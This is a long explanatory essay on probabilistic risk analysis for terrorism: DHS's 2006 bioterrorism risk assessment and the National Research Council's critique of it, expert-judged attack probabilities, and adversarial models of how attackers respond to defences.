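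Officials also cannot rank different threats by conditional risk, because doing so in effect assumes that all the threats are equally likely. Suppose one kind of attack would succeed 28% of the time and cause a loss of $10 billion, while another would succeed 5% of the time and cause a loss of $2 billion. The expected loss per attempt is 28 times as large for the first ($2.8 billion, compared with $100 million), but the second is the larger risk if people attempt it a hundred times as often.

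Mueller and Stewart describe a related mistake at the Department of Homeland Security. The department often scored a possible target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A vulnerable and important target could therefore qualify for protection even if there was no chance of an attack, and therefore no risk.

The method also doesn't determine how strong the postulated attacker should be. If the NRC describes a team of three, a plant can be highly effective against three attackers and still be helpless against twelve. A larger team would require more guards, and there is no obvious point at which the NRC should stop enlarging it. When officials choose a limit, they are often judging that stronger attackers are too unlikely to plan for, or that someone else should stop them. The old belief that intelligence agencies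 would detect a larger conspiracy was an estimate of attack probability, although nobody gave it a number. AI developers make a similar judgement when they choose capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

### Whether risk methods could do better

At the request of Congress, a committee of the U.S. National Research Council examined whether PRA could improve security at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites (*Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems*, 2011). The cost of securing the sites had risen from $550 million in 2002 to around $930 million in 2010, according to a press release, *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011).

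The committee advised against using PRA to design security for these sites "at this time", mainly because analysts had no comprehensive basis for defining the strategies a creative adversary might use or their chances of success. This objection is broader than that of Rasmussen's team, which lacked a way to estimate the probability of sabotage. If the committee was right, setting *a* to 1 does not solve the problem, because the estimate of effectiveness covers only the attacks the analyst has imagined. The attacker in the worked example might have a better than 28% chance of success by a route missing from the diagram.

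The National Research Council committee found weaknesses in the attack scenarios that the sites used to design and test their defences, in how security measures depended on one another, and in how the Department of Energy worked with outside organisations that would help respond to an attack. It recommended considering a wider range of attackers and tactics, using creative methods to generate scenarios, and tracking what information an adversary could obtain about each site.

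The committee still recommended some of the tools of PRA for understanding vulnerabilities and deciding how to use limited resources. But it held that no risk method could determine how much the security programme should cost, and that the government had to decide how much risk to accept. The public version of the report gives the committee's recommendations and main reasons but omits its findings, which were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check the evidence from the sites.

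Supporters of risk-informed security can accept much of this and still use probabilities for what happens after an attack begins. In a pilot study at the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota, engineers calculated how effectively the guards could defeat attackers in several scenarios. Such figures can help an owner compare two arrangements of guards against the same attack without estimating how likely that attack is. But they are only as good as the choice of scenarios, which was one of the committee's main concerns.

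Mueller and Stewart argue that officials should estimate the attack probability too. They point out that there are plenty of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. They also cite a 2010 report in which another National Research Council committee criticised the Department of Homeland Security for ranking relative risks without trying to measure absolute ones. Their argument is stronger for a national budget than for a single nuclear site, because the national record contains many attacks on ordinary targets but offers little evidence about an assault on a reactor. The American standard for reactor PRAs excludes deliberate threats, although Mueller and Stewart say that analysts of nuclear accidents already consider them explicitly.

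Mueller and Stewart also draw evidence from insurance. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which they infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year. They ask why the department can't make such estimates when companies will risk their own money on them. The inference depends on an attack destroying the whole property. If the typical loss were only a tenth of the property's value, the same premium would be consistent with a chance of about 1 in 3,000 a year. The premium may also be low partly because the government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism.

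## Attack probabilities as expert judgement

Mueller and Stewart want officials to estimate the probability of an attack, but nobody can count assaults on reactors or releases of smallpox the way engineers count pump failures. Supporters of quantification reply that they don't need a count because they treat this probability as a degree of belief.

### A number for a belief

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argue that an intelligence analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack is a belief about what a terrorist might do, based on intelligence reports, experience and judgement. They quote the engineer George Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." On this view, an attack probability is the same kind of quantity as a pump's failure rate, and the two differ only in how much evidence supports them.

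Even a little evidence can change an analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 20. Twenty years then pass without an attempt. The chance of this was 98% at the lower rate but only 12% at the higher one. Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence, cuts the analyst's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 11%, and the average falls to about 1 in 84. But the same 20 years do little to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, because a quiet period is almost certain at either rate. For attacks that rare, the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

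Critics object that intelligence is too patchy to support a probability. Ezell and colleagues answer that governments already act on judgements of how likely an attack is, and that putting those judgements in words causes confusion. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". State Department staff took this to mean odds well below even, but Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant a 65% chance. When Kent asked his colleagues on the estimate what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had used numbers, they would have seen that they disagreed, though not who was right.

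Budget decisions also imply judgements about the probability of attack. An owner who rejects the upgrade in the earlier break-even example as too expensive is acting as though the chance of an attempted attack is below about 1 in 900 a year. If the owner never states that figure, nobody else can challenge it. The inference is approximate, since an owner might buy the upgrade to satisfy a regulator or reassure the neighbours.

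### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts usually write the risk of terrorism as:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This is the security engineers' equation, with the attack probability called threat and the attacker's chance of success called vulnerability. But here analysts estimate the threat instead of setting it to 1. Ezell and colleagues accept that threat is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. They cite a 2004 article by John Garrick and colleagues, which recommended PRA for terrorism and specifically for estimating attack probabilities.

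Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, show how the estimate might work. Experts first judge the chance that a group will attempt any attack in a given period, using intelligence or the group's past record. The model then divides that chance among the possible weapons according to how attractive each would be to the group. In an illustration with invented numbers, one group has a 40% chance of attempting an attack:

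| Attack | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence (arbitrary units) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Smallpox | 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.124 | 0.6 | 100 | 7.4 |
| Repeated conventional attacks on cities | 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.188 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" | 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.17 |

Conventional attacks are the most likely, but the warhead is the largest risk, which a planner who looked only at likelihood would miss. Consequences alone would not distinguish conventional attacks from the dirty bomb, although their risks differ tenfold. The ranking is also sensitive to the probability estimates. If the group were a third as likely to choose the warhead, the warhead's risk would fall to 6.7, below that of smallpox.

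Paté-Cornell and Guikema argue that splitting the problem into parts limits bias, because specialists judge only the part they know. Some of the experts they interviewed had ranked whole threats by instinct. Bioterrorism specialists tended to worry more about biological attacks than specialists in nuclear weapons did, and several admitted they had not really tried to judge how likely the less familiar scenarios were.

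In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the multiplication formula could mislead officials even with reasonable inputs. One of his objections was that it ignores correlation between threat and vulnerability. Suppose officials think a site's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, the yearly chance of an attack is 10% and the attack has an 80% chance of success. If they are strong, the figures are 2% and 20%. Multiplying the average threat (6%) by the average vulnerability (50%) gives 3%. But the yearly chance of a successful attack is 8% with weak defences and 0.4% with strong ones, an average of 4.2%. The formula's figure is too low because attackers are more likely to strike when the defences are weak.

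Ezell and colleagues define vulnerability as the chance of success given that an attack occurs, which makes the multiplication valid under the rules of probability. Most attacks in the example would meet weak defences, so this chance is 70%, and 6% × 70% gives the correct 4.2%. The definition also makes the specialist's job harder, because an engineer who rates a fence has to consider who would choose to climb it.

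Cox also objected that officials cannot add up risks calculated for separate targets, or use them to divide a budget. If an attack on a power station would shut down a hospital, the risk figures for the two sites may include the same deaths. A site with a risk of $10 million a year may also be a poor place to spend money if no affordable measure would help, while a $1 million measure might halve a $4 million risk elsewhere. Analysts can deal with both problems by calculating the total risk with and without each measure, as Paté-Cornell and Guikema do, instead of ranking the targets.

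His remaining objection was that threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. Ezell and colleagues would accept that they are subjective, since they hold that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows. They recommend that experts assume a stated baseline of defences and terrorist capabilities, then revise their estimates when the defences change. This removes much of the ambiguity, but the experts have to predict how attackers will react to each change.

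### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made the main real-world attempt to use expert attack probabilities. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS completed the first in January 2006, using a computer model built by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them in the United States.

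The method came from nuclear safety. DHS credited it to nuclear reports that built on the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. That study's team had found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage. Even so, in slides that DHS (2008) released, Richard Denning of Battelle described the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of its 2008 review, sets out the event tree. It has 17 stages, and the number of options at each stage is in brackets:

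| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Selection | 1. How often the group attempts attacks (4); 2. type of target (8); 3. agent (28); 4. method of release (9) |
| Acquisition | 5. How the group obtains the agent (4); 6. whether the authorities intervene (2) |
| Production | 7–11. Where and how the group produces and processes the agent (2, 3, 3, 3, 2); 12. whether the authorities intervene (2) |
| Transport and storage | 13. How the group moves and stores the agent (3); 14. whether the authorities intervene (2) |
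| Attack | 15. Whether the authorities intervene (2); 16. whether further attacks are possible (2) |
| Response | 17. How the defenders detect the attack (3) |

The options multiply to about a billion paths. Many end early, for example because the group fails to make the agent. One agent had only 1,184 scenarios, while the largest tree had 192,928.

Each possible choice by a terrorist and each possible success by a defender had a probability. Panels of specialists, most of them from Battelle, agreed on an expected value for each probability and apparently on a range around it. DHS also consulted intelligence analysts about the terrorists' decisions.

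DHS ran the calculation for one agent at a time, assuming that the group had chosen that agent. The computer drew a probability for each option from the experts' ranges and combined the probability of every path with an estimate of the deaths that path would cause. DHS repeated this 500 times to show how much the answer varied, then weighted the results by the experts' probability that terrorists would choose each agent.

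A typical path might have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people or more. The risk comes from adding up a great many such paths, each of which contributes little.

DHS divided every result by the total mean risk of all 28 agents, so that the means added up to 1. It then reported each agent's mean and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Officials could therefore see that one agent carried, say, four times the risk of another, but not how many deaths to expect from either.

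### The 2008 review and the reply

DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the method. The Council's committee included specialists in statistics, medicine and military operations research. In its final report, the committee advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee considered it inappropriate to rely only on expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and said that for a problem this complex, the probability of each decision should be an output of the analysis, not an input.

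The committee objected that if scientists discovered an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the model would raise the estimated deaths but leave the probability of terrorists choosing that agent unchanged. DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the estimates already reflected an intelligent opponent. This is a fair defence of the original estimates, but when the facts change, the probabilities stay the same until someone asks the analysts again.

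*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, restated the criticism with an analogy to September 2001. Experts using the DHS method, they wrote, would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is weaker than the rest of their case, because one exact plot among thousands should have a small probability, and the total risk summed over all plots can still be large. The multiplication does harm if experts give too little weight to the options a capable attacker would prefer, or if officials judge each plot by itself.

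The criticism of the normalised results is stronger. In the committee's hypothetical example, cheap detectors and rapid quarantine cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, yet no number in the DHS ranking changes. DHS replied that it had explained the calculation, that officials at the White House and in the department had wanted relative risks, and that it could easily restore the absolute figures. Ezell and colleagues point out that relative figures are also easier for experts to judge. An expert may be able to say that a dirty bomb is more likely than a nuclear explosion without being able to say how likely either is. But an official deciding how much to spend on biodefence needs to know the total risk.

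The normalisation also hid much of what was in dispute. Any factor that raises the frequency of all attacks equally cancels out when DHS divides by the total. DHS used this to defend itself over a mathematical error. If a group has carried out one attack, and each further attack succeeds with probability *λ* until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − *λ*). At *λ* = 0.9 this is 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and Battelle's first correction gave 91. DHS called the original a typographical error and said it did not affect the ranking, because it changed only the overall frequency, and that even the absolute risk would have changed only by a factor of two. If DHS was right about the ranking, the experts' estimate of how often terrorists would attack also made little difference to the published results.

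The experts' view of which agent terrorists would choose did matter. They gave three of the 28 agents a combined 80% chance of being chosen. The committee pointed out that readers could not easily learn this from the report, so they could not tell whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because the experts expected terrorists to pick it. Ranking by agent could also obscure cost-effective measures, such as a cheap one that worked against several agents outside the top group.

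DHS said that the committee had also made errors. According to DHS, the committee had criticised a disease-spread model planned for 2008, while the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only 6 of the 28 agents. DHS also said that a simpler scoring method, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

DHS asked Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt the wider question of whether PRA suits terrorism at all. In May 2008 they reported the views of seven risk specialists. Garrick, Paté-Cornell and three others agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using PRA alone, but wanted to supplement it rather than replace it. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) then made the same case in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*. The poll shows that the approach had respectable support, but it is weak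 evidence about the 2006 assessment, which the seven did not necessarily know. A later article with Ezell as lead author was not independent of DHS, since its second author, Steven Bennett, had managed the assessment.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. The committee thought probability theory was suitable for the task and recommended that DHS keep consulting experts while adding models of the attacker. Ezell and colleagues also wanted several methods and agreed that attack probabilities must change with the defences. They argue persuasively that experts may reasonably give such probabilities, but the committee is more persuasive about this particular assessment, which used thousands of expert judgements to produce a ranking that nobody could convert back into a risk.

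### How errors build up

Uncertainty also accumulates in long chains of judgements. One part of the DHS model estimated how much agent an attack would release by multiplying a target quantity by five factors, for production, processing, storage and so on, with values based partly on expert opinion. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the true value of each factor lies between a third of their best estimate and three times it. For a factor with a best estimate of 0.1, that range is about 0.03 to 0.3.

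How uncertain the product is depends on whether the errors are independent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each logarithm has an independent, bell-shaped error (a lognormal distribution), some errors will be high and others low, so they partly cancel. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all the errors lean the same way, nothing cancels, and the factor is 3⁵, or 243. For cases in between, where each pair of errors has a correlation *ρ*, it is 3 to the power √(5 + 20*ρ*):

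| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty in the product, either way | Range around a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 in 117,000 to 1 in 860 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 140 |
| 1 | 243 | 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the uncertainty, so splitting a problem into parts helps most when the people judging the parts make unrelated mistakes.

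Specialists on terrorism often make related errors because they read the same reports. Suppose an intelligence report credits a group with a skilled microbiologist who doesn't exist. Everyone who trusts the report will overestimate the group's chances of obtaining a biological agent, growing it and processing it. The errors at these three stages of the tree then have a single source.

A shared source also makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 20 is about as accurate as two independent experts, and a panel of 200 is hardly better. The experts may still agree closely because they have all read the same report, and an analyst who mistakes their agreement for evidence will make the range too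 narrow. The 2006 assessment was exposed to this error, since most of its experts worked for one contractor and gave their answers as a group consensus. Agreement between the event tree and the simpler scoring method is also less reassuring if both relied on the same opinions.

The committee advised DHS to ask experts for a single probability at each fork instead of a range, because only the mean affects the expected number of deaths. That is correct for a single fork, but for a path with several forks it is correct only if the errors at different forks are independent. For example, an expert might think it equally likely that a group has a 30% chance of success at each of two forks or a 10% chance at each. Multiplying the means gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but the average chance of succeeding at both forks is 5%. The relative gap grows with the number of forks. With five, the product of the means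 is 0.03%, while the correct average is about 0.12%.

An analyst can reduce the problem by making the shared uncertainty a fork in the tree. The first fork might be whether the group has a skilled microbiologist, and the experts would then judge each later step twice, once assuming it does and once assuming it doesn't. Questioning experts separately before they meet also helps, as does choosing people who rely on different sources. DHS planned to draw on a much wider pool of experts for its next assessment, but a wider pool cannot correct an error in a report that all of them have read.

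### How insurers set the frequency

Companies that sell risk models to insurers also rely on expert judgement. According to Ezell and von Winterfeldt's note for DHS, several of these companies divide possible attacks by target, weapon and means of delivery, much as an event tree does, and ask experts for the relative probability of each combination. To price a policy, an insurer also needs to know how often attacks will happen.

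*A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005), written for an American debate on government support for terrorism insurance, describes how the modelling firm RMS treated the frequency of attacks. Gordon Woo, who worked for RMS, thought that minor attacks might occur more or less at random but major ones did not. A government cannot prevent the next hurricane, but after a major attack it tightens borders, passes new laws and spends more on security, which makes another successful attack less likely. If major attacks occurred purely at random, at an average of one a year, about 8% of years would have three or more, but Woo considered three separate major attacks in a year extremely unlikely. The National Research Council made a similar criticism of the 2006 assessment, which had assumed a constant rate of attacks even though any detected attack would probably change it.

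Woo proposed estimating the rate of successful attacks from what investigators know about terrorist networks and how many plots the authorities stop. If a network starts 10 major plots a year and the authorities stop 95% of them, one succeeds every two years on average. If they stop 98%, one succeeds every five years. Arrests and failed plots provide some evidence even when successful attacks are rare, although nobody can count the plots that the planners abandoned and the authorities never discovered.

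The paper is a vendor's account of its own method, and Woo describes the principles but not the rates that RMS used. He hoped that better models would eventually make insurers less dependent on government support, but conceded that even an insurer reasonably confident in its estimates might refuse to cover the most extreme attacks without a government guarantee.

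## Modelling the attacker's choices

The National Research Council committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment wanted analysts to calculate the probability of each terrorist decision. To do this, an analyst describes what attackers want, know and can do, then works out which attack they would choose. The probability of an attack can then change when the defences change.

Suppose terrorists might attack a bridge or a tunnel. A successful attack on either would cause a loss of 100, and an attempt on either has a 50% chance of success, so the expected loss per attack is 50. Experts judge that the next attack has an 80% chance of targeting the bridge and a 20% chance of targeting the tunnel. Officials protect the bridge, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%.

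If the experts' probabilities stay fixed, the expected loss falls to 18. The bridge contributes 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 and the tunnel contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. But attackers who notice the new guards on the bridge may go to the tunnel instead:

| Share of bridge attackers who switch | Chance the attack is on the bridge | Chance it is on the tunnel | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
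| None | 80% | 20% | 18 |
| 60% | 32% | 68% | 37.2 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 50 |

If everyone switches, the protection achieves nothing. Suppose instead that officials could spread the same money across both targets and cut the chance of success at each to 30%. The expected loss would then be 30 whichever target the attacker chose. Guarding only the bridge looks better if the probability of an attack on each target is treated as fixed, but it is the better policy only if fewer than 37.5% of the bridge attackers switch. The example leaves out deterrence.

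### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to treating an attack probability like a pump's failure rate, an approach Ezell and colleagues take. Attackers act on their own knowledge, which may include the defender's risk analysis.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and so chooses the third. The ranking is then self-defeating, since the attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might copy whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed. That ranking is self-fulfilling, and a random one would have been just as accurate. Both attackers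 are rather contrived, and a defender can avoid these problems by keeping the analysis secret.

Secrecy doesn't protect against an attacker who is willing to wait. Suppose the chance of success at a site changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who picks a random day succeeds half the time, but one who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. An engineer therefore can't give a single figure for the chance that an attack succeeds without knowing how patient the attackers are.

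In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker who does research has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides agree that plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or divide the budget, which cuts the toll of either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and so should choose B, which makes spending everything on B the obvious defence.

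But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B now saves an average of 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | No defence | All spent on B | Budget divided |
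|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The bottom row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans will work and gives up if neither will.

The defender can misjudge the attacker's choice even with well-calibrated experts, meaning that events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Their estimates of success are correct, but the attacker will have better information when choosing. Depending on what the attacker can learn, the probability of an attack using plan A is 0%, 30% or 40%.

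Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Dividing the budget limits expected deaths to 144,000, while defending only against B could leave them at 342,000. But if the attacker can't find out anything useful, dividing the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than spending it all on B.

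Some research can't change the attacker's choice, so the defender can ignore it. For example, if research could only move B's estimated chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B whatever the findings.

Brown and Cox also say that the risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker sometimes learns that neither will work. Their figures don't support this if risk means expected deaths. The chance of an attempt falls to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, so expected deaths without any defence are 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can learn nothing useful.

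Records of past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox give invented data for two types of attack, which elite and ordinary attackers carry out with different success:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

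Both groups succeed more often with type B, but type A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only the totals will therefore think type A is the greater weakness. If the defender blocked type A and everyone moved to type B, with each group keeping its current success rate for that type, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. However, the 91% figure comes from only 11 attacks, and the example doesn't explain why elite attackers nearly always chose the type that worked less well for them.

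Defenders could still use expert probabilities. A defender who knew that the attacker could test plan B would give plan A a 40% chance and divide the budget. Brown and Cox accept this, and say the error comes from leaving out what the attacker may learn. Ezell and colleagues' experts could try to allow for this learning in their estimates, but few people could mentally work through the calculations behind the table of expected deaths.

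### Defender, attacker, defender

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, proposed a model with three moves. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees some or all of it and chooses an attack, and the defender then acts to limit the damage. Chance still determines whether the attacker carries out the plan properly, whether the defender detects it and how many people die. They illustrated the model with a bioterrorism example that used invented data.

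An analyst solves such a model backwards, first finding the defender's best response to each possible attack, then the attack the attacker would choose knowing those responses, and finally the investment that leaves the defender best off.

Suppose an attacker can use anthrax or plague, and the defender can buy either an anthrax vaccine or detectors that give early warning of both. The expected deaths below assume that the defender responds to each attack as well as possible with what is available. A conventional assessment gives anthrax an 80% chance and plague a 20% chance:

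| Investment | Deaths from anthrax | Deaths from plague | Average with fixed probabilities | If the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Anthrax vaccine | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| Detectors | 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

The detectors are a better investment than the vaccine, because an attacker who knows about the vaccine will use plague and kill 6,000. The vaccine looks best, at 2,800 deaths, when the probabilities are fixed. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), a press release about the paper, that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk.

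An attacker can also get round a vaccine by modifying the same agent instead of switching to another. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this escalating. In the example, a modified anthrax strain would need its own column.

An appendix to the committee's 2008 review contains a stricter version. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, divide a limited budget to minimise the greatest risk an attacker could then cause. The result is cautious, because an attacker who chooses differently from the one in the model does no more harm than the model predicts.

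Like the design basis threat, such a model assumes an attack and looks for the worst one, but it also lets the attacker respond to each possible defence. The 5,000 deaths in the detectors row are therefore a conditional risk. Parnell, Smith and Moxley accepted this. According to the press release, they thought assessing the probabilities of attackers' decisions would not improve security. They still wanted to use PRA to assess attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of attacks.

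### Adversarial risk analysis

A model that always predicts the worst attack assumes that the attacker wants whatever the defender most fears. Game theory allows for other aims. Its standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. This solution requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs, which Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider unrealistic for terrorism because both sides try to conceal them. More advanced game theory allows each side to have secrets, but still assumes that each knows what probabilities the other assigns to those secrets.

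David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009, mainly with auctions in mind. The analyst advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain. The analyst works out what the attacker might want and believe, then calculates the probability of each attack from this instead of asking experts for it.

Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with invented figures for a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing about the marshals. The analysis has four steps.

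The defender is a government deciding whether to use marshals against hijackings. A hijacking has a 10% chance of success with marshals and an 80% chance without them. On the government's scale of 0 to 100, avoiding a successful hijacking is worth 100 without marshals but 80 with them, because marshals are costly. A successful hijacking is worth 10 without marshals and 0 with them.

**The government can put distributions on the attacker's aims and beliefs.** It thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces Class I terrorists and a 20% chance that it faces Class II. For Class I, the value of a successful hijacking is between 50 and 100, and the value of not trying is between 0 and 50. These terrorists may put their chance of success anywhere from 0 to 50% with marshals on board and from 50% to 100% without. The government also has to estimate how likely these terrorists think it is that marshals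 are on board.

A computer repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and works out what terrorists with those aims and beliefs would do. In one draw, the terrorists might value success at 90, failure at 0 and not trying at 20. They expect a 20% chance of success with marshals and 80% without, and think that marshals are 60% likely. Their overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, so the attempt is worth 0.44 × 90, or about 40. They attack because this is more than the 20 they assign to not trying. If they were certain that there were marshals, the attempt would be worth only 18 and they would not attack.

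Over 10,000 draws, attacking was the better choice in 84% of cases for Class I attackers and 39% for Class II. Weighting these by the chance of facing each class gives an attack probability of 75%. The government can then compare using marshals, which scores 74.0, with not using them, which scores 45.9.

As in break-even analysis, the estimate of the attack probability doesn't need to be very accurate. Given the government's own values, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability is above about 31%, so they would be justified even against a group made up entirely of Class II terrorists.

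The hardest input to estimate is what the terrorists believe about the marshals. For Class I, Rios and Rios Insua estimate it by simulating how the terrorists might analyse the government's decision. That requires an estimate of what the terrorists think the government expects them to do, and the reasoning could go on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the government has no more information to add, and use a distribution that expresses ignorance. If the recommendation depends on that last distribution, the government needs better intelligence before relying on the recommendation.

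### Predicting how many attackers switch

If attackers can see the defences, the analyst repeats the simulation for each defence to get a separate set of attack probabilities. In the bridge and tunnel example, this provides the missing estimate of how many attackers switch.

Suppose the attacker knows the chances of success and chooses the target with the higher expected value. Before officials protect the bridge, success is equally likely at either target, so the attacker chooses the bridge if it is worth more to them than the tunnel. Afterwards, success is five times as likely at the tunnel, so the attacker chooses the bridge only if it is worth more than five times as much. If officials think there is an 80% chance that the bridge is worth more and a 32% chance that it is worth over five times as much, the probability of an attack on the bridge falls from 80% to 32%. This matches the case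 in which 60% of the bridge attackers switch, where the expected loss is 37.2.

The fixed probabilities now look like a strong assumption about motives. The bridge's probability stays at 80% only if every attacker who prefers the bridge values it at more than five times the tunnel's value. Officials who doubt that should expect a loss above 18, even if they can't say how far above.

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy also tried to predict such shifts in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (2007), which includes attackers' changing preferences in a framework for protecting infrastructure. Rios and Rios Insua object to Paté-Cornell and Guikema's method of dividing the probability among attacks in proportion to their appeal, because an attacker who wants the best result would always choose the most attractive attack. If one attack is worth 60 to a group and another 40, the group should choose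 the first every time, not 60% of the time. In adversarial risk analysis, the probabilities come from the defender's uncertainty about how much each attack is worth to the attacker.

A defender can also use the method to exploit an attacker's mistake. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and each site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker doesn't know how she has divided them, but will see any resources she moves. She believes he overestimates what Site 1 has. Under the model, she should move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, because he will probably still think Site 1 is stronger and attack Site 2.

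The calculation gives a 94% chance that the attacker chooses Site 2, where the defence now has 65% of the resources. With an equal division, the attacked site has a 50% chance of surviving, whatever he knows. With the new division, that chance rises to about 63% if the defender's model of him is right, but falls to 35% if he knows the true division, because he will then attack Site 1.

### Comparing methods on cargo screening

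Radiation screening of shipping containers shows what a fixed attack probability can leave out. *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* (Merrick and McLay, 2010) started from an earlier estimate of a 10% chance that someone would try to smuggle radiological material into the United States by container within ten years. Some 204 million containers would arrive in that time, so the chance that a given container held such material was about 5 in 10 billion.

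Merrick and McLay put the cost of a dirty-bomb attack at $40 billion and the chance that smuggled material would lead to one at 50%. The expected loss is $10 per container. Screening costs $6 per container and detects 80% of real threats, but it raises a false alarm for 2.5% of harmless containers (ceramic tiles can set it off). Screening 10 billion containers would produce four true alarms and about 250 million false ones. After an alarm, the expected loss from letting a container through is about $320, while an inspection costs $600. On these figures, inspecting the container isn't worthwhile, so screening it isn't either.

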